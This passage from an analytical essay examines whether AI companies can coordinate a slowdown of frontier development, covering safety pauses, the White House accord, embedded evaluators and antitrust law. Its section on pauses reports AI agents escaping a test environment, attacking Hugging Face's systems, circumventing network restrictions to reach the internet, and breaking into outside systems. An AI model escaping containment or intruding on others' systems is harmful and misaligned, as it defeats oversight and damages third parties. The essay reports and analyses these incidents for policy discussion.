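The law now limits how far companies can retreat from their commitments. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. California requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and publicly justify important changes, though they can still weaken it.

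### Pauses after accidents

AI companies did slow down in 2026. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a different model still in development, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

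OpenAI also paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold and began rewriting its safety framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. The new version may drop the clause about rivals.

On September 20, another OpenAI model got around the network restrictions on its training environment and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back, and acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases.

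Anthropic had accidents too, in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. At the end of August, it said it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These were sacrifices in a fast-moving business, and they count against the view that competition prevents companies from slowing down. But each company was responding to problems with its own models, and OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in a briefing that work would stay paused for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. She didn't make the pause depend on what Anthropic or Google did.

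The pauses are also weak evidence of whether a company would join a slowdown. Even a company determined to win the race would stop a model that was breaking into other people's computers, because it would fear lawsuits and investigations and a model that ignores its instructions is a poor product.

### A call to slow down and an accord that doesn't

The public campaign for a joint slowdown began in July 2026 with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. The letter didn't bind any company.

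On September 12, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". It proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, then coordination within the industry, then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match that commitment, and Musk endorsed the essay.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less enthusiastic. He argued that AI companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behavior, since customers won't buy a dangerous product. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that he drew a comparison with cars, saying that refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe is quite different from giving up on building better ones. If he is right, careful development is in each company's interest whatever its rivals do, and companies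 don't need a pact. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, but much less so for a disaster whose victims are mostly other people, or for a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

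None of the accord's four layers limits how fast anyone develops AI, which may be why Zuckerberg could sign it. The accord is not legally enforceable, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method.

After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies that signed the accord had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They were also to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim to hold the first board reviews by the same date. A signatory could do very little before these deadlines and still be on schedule.

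### Letting outsiders in

There has been more progress on the pledge to embed evaluators. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

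In mid-October Anthropic went further and gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised.

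| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | Materials agreed in advance for each assessment |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, except customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture | Only some staff, and no access to the company's internal chat |
| Length | No end date announced | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce's first assessment |
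| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Varies; Apollo will publish two reports, but needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to use what staff tell it |

Within a day, Altman echoed Amodei's statement, but OpenAI took two months to act on it, and its arrangement was narrower than Anthropic's. None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

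CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also fired three employees in October. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

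Accepting embedded evaluators is a more informative signal than most pledges by Kydd's test for reassuring gestures, because a company with something to hide has more to fear than an honest one from six outsiders who can read its internal documents and publish what they find. Narrowing the evaluators' access weakens the signal, because the company can then steer them away from anything embarrassing.

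Even wide access may leave evaluators uncertain about a lot. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluators can often learn little from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. But an evaluator doesn't need to predict a model's behavior to find out whether a company has started a large training run. For an agreement to slow AI development, detecting such runs matters more than predicting behavior, since rivals could respond sooner if they knew about one another's internal progress.

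### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

The law firm Holland & Knight warns that under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, a court could see a pact on the pace of AI development as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its motive. He thinks the companies should have emphasized joint work on safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. He thinks the law protects these agreements under a doctrine that lets companies limit competition when a legitimate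 joint project requires it.

Competition law can also promote safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean up emissions more than the law required. AI companies that agreed to hold back safeguards could face a similar charge, so the law discourages rivals from jointly lowering their standards as well as from jointly slowing down.

A company can legally slow down alone, and a rival can independently decide to do the same. But publicly saying "we will if they will" may be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts, of inviting a competitor to collude. Its chief executive had told analysts on a public call that Valassis would raise prices, but would return to a price war if its rival kept pursuing its customers. An AI company that made a similar offer about the pace of development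 would have a better motive, but the offer would take much the same form. Companies would face less legal risk if they lobbied the government together to impose a slowdown on all of them.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Both could be right, because sharing information about dangerous behavior is very different from agreeing when to release a model. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that by October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

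FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, since each could protect them from competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. They have a point, because in some of Fudenberg and Koh's cases the slowdown that suits two companies best is more dangerous than pacing, and an exemption wouldn't by itself stop them from choosing it.

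Officials have suggested using existing law instead. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was considering an update to guidelines that let companies share information about cyberattacks. He also offered to meet any AI company with a concern, but said on September 17 that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Companies can also ask the department whether it would object to a specific plan.

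Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the cybersecurity guidelines don't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. New guidelines also wouldn't stop private lawsuits. At least one suit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

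### Tipping, reciprocity or talk?

Safety frameworks have spread from one company to a dozen. This looks a little like tipping, but the Seoul deadline and the new laws could also explain it, and a framework is easy to adopt if the company can rewrite it. The 2026 accord hasn't spread in this way. Microsoft signed the White House commitments in 2023 but not the accord, and it doesn't seem to have suffered for staying out.

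Altman's pledge is the best candidate for reciprocity because he explicitly offered to match a rival, though the match that followed was only partial. If Anthropic now cut METR's access to the level OpenAI allows, that would also be reciprocity, but toward a weaker commitment. The training pauses don't fit this pattern because no firm was matching another.

So far the accord resembles cheap talk. Its signatories promised controls that several of them already had or were planning, and in return they got a White House ceremony and an administration content to let them police themselves. The deadlines could change this if a company misses one and the White House or the other signatories object.

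A handful of companies is too small a sample to show which explanation is right, especially when the same events affected all of them. The attack on Hugging Face frightened the whole industry. Politicians and employees were pressing OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, and both companies were preparing to go public. Each might have accepted evaluators even if the other had refused.

Suppose a company is 80% likely to match a rival's pledge if it cares about reciprocity and 60% likely if it is only responding to public pressure. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely would be 57% confident in reciprocity after seeing one match. Reaching 95% would take 11 independent matches in a row, and several pledges from the same autumn are not independent.

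A company's slowdown would be more informative if the company had suffered no accident, slowed down after evaluators confirmed that a rival had slowed down, and then sped up when the rival did. Announcing this condition beforehand would make the evidence clearer, but the company's antitrust lawyers would probably advise against it.
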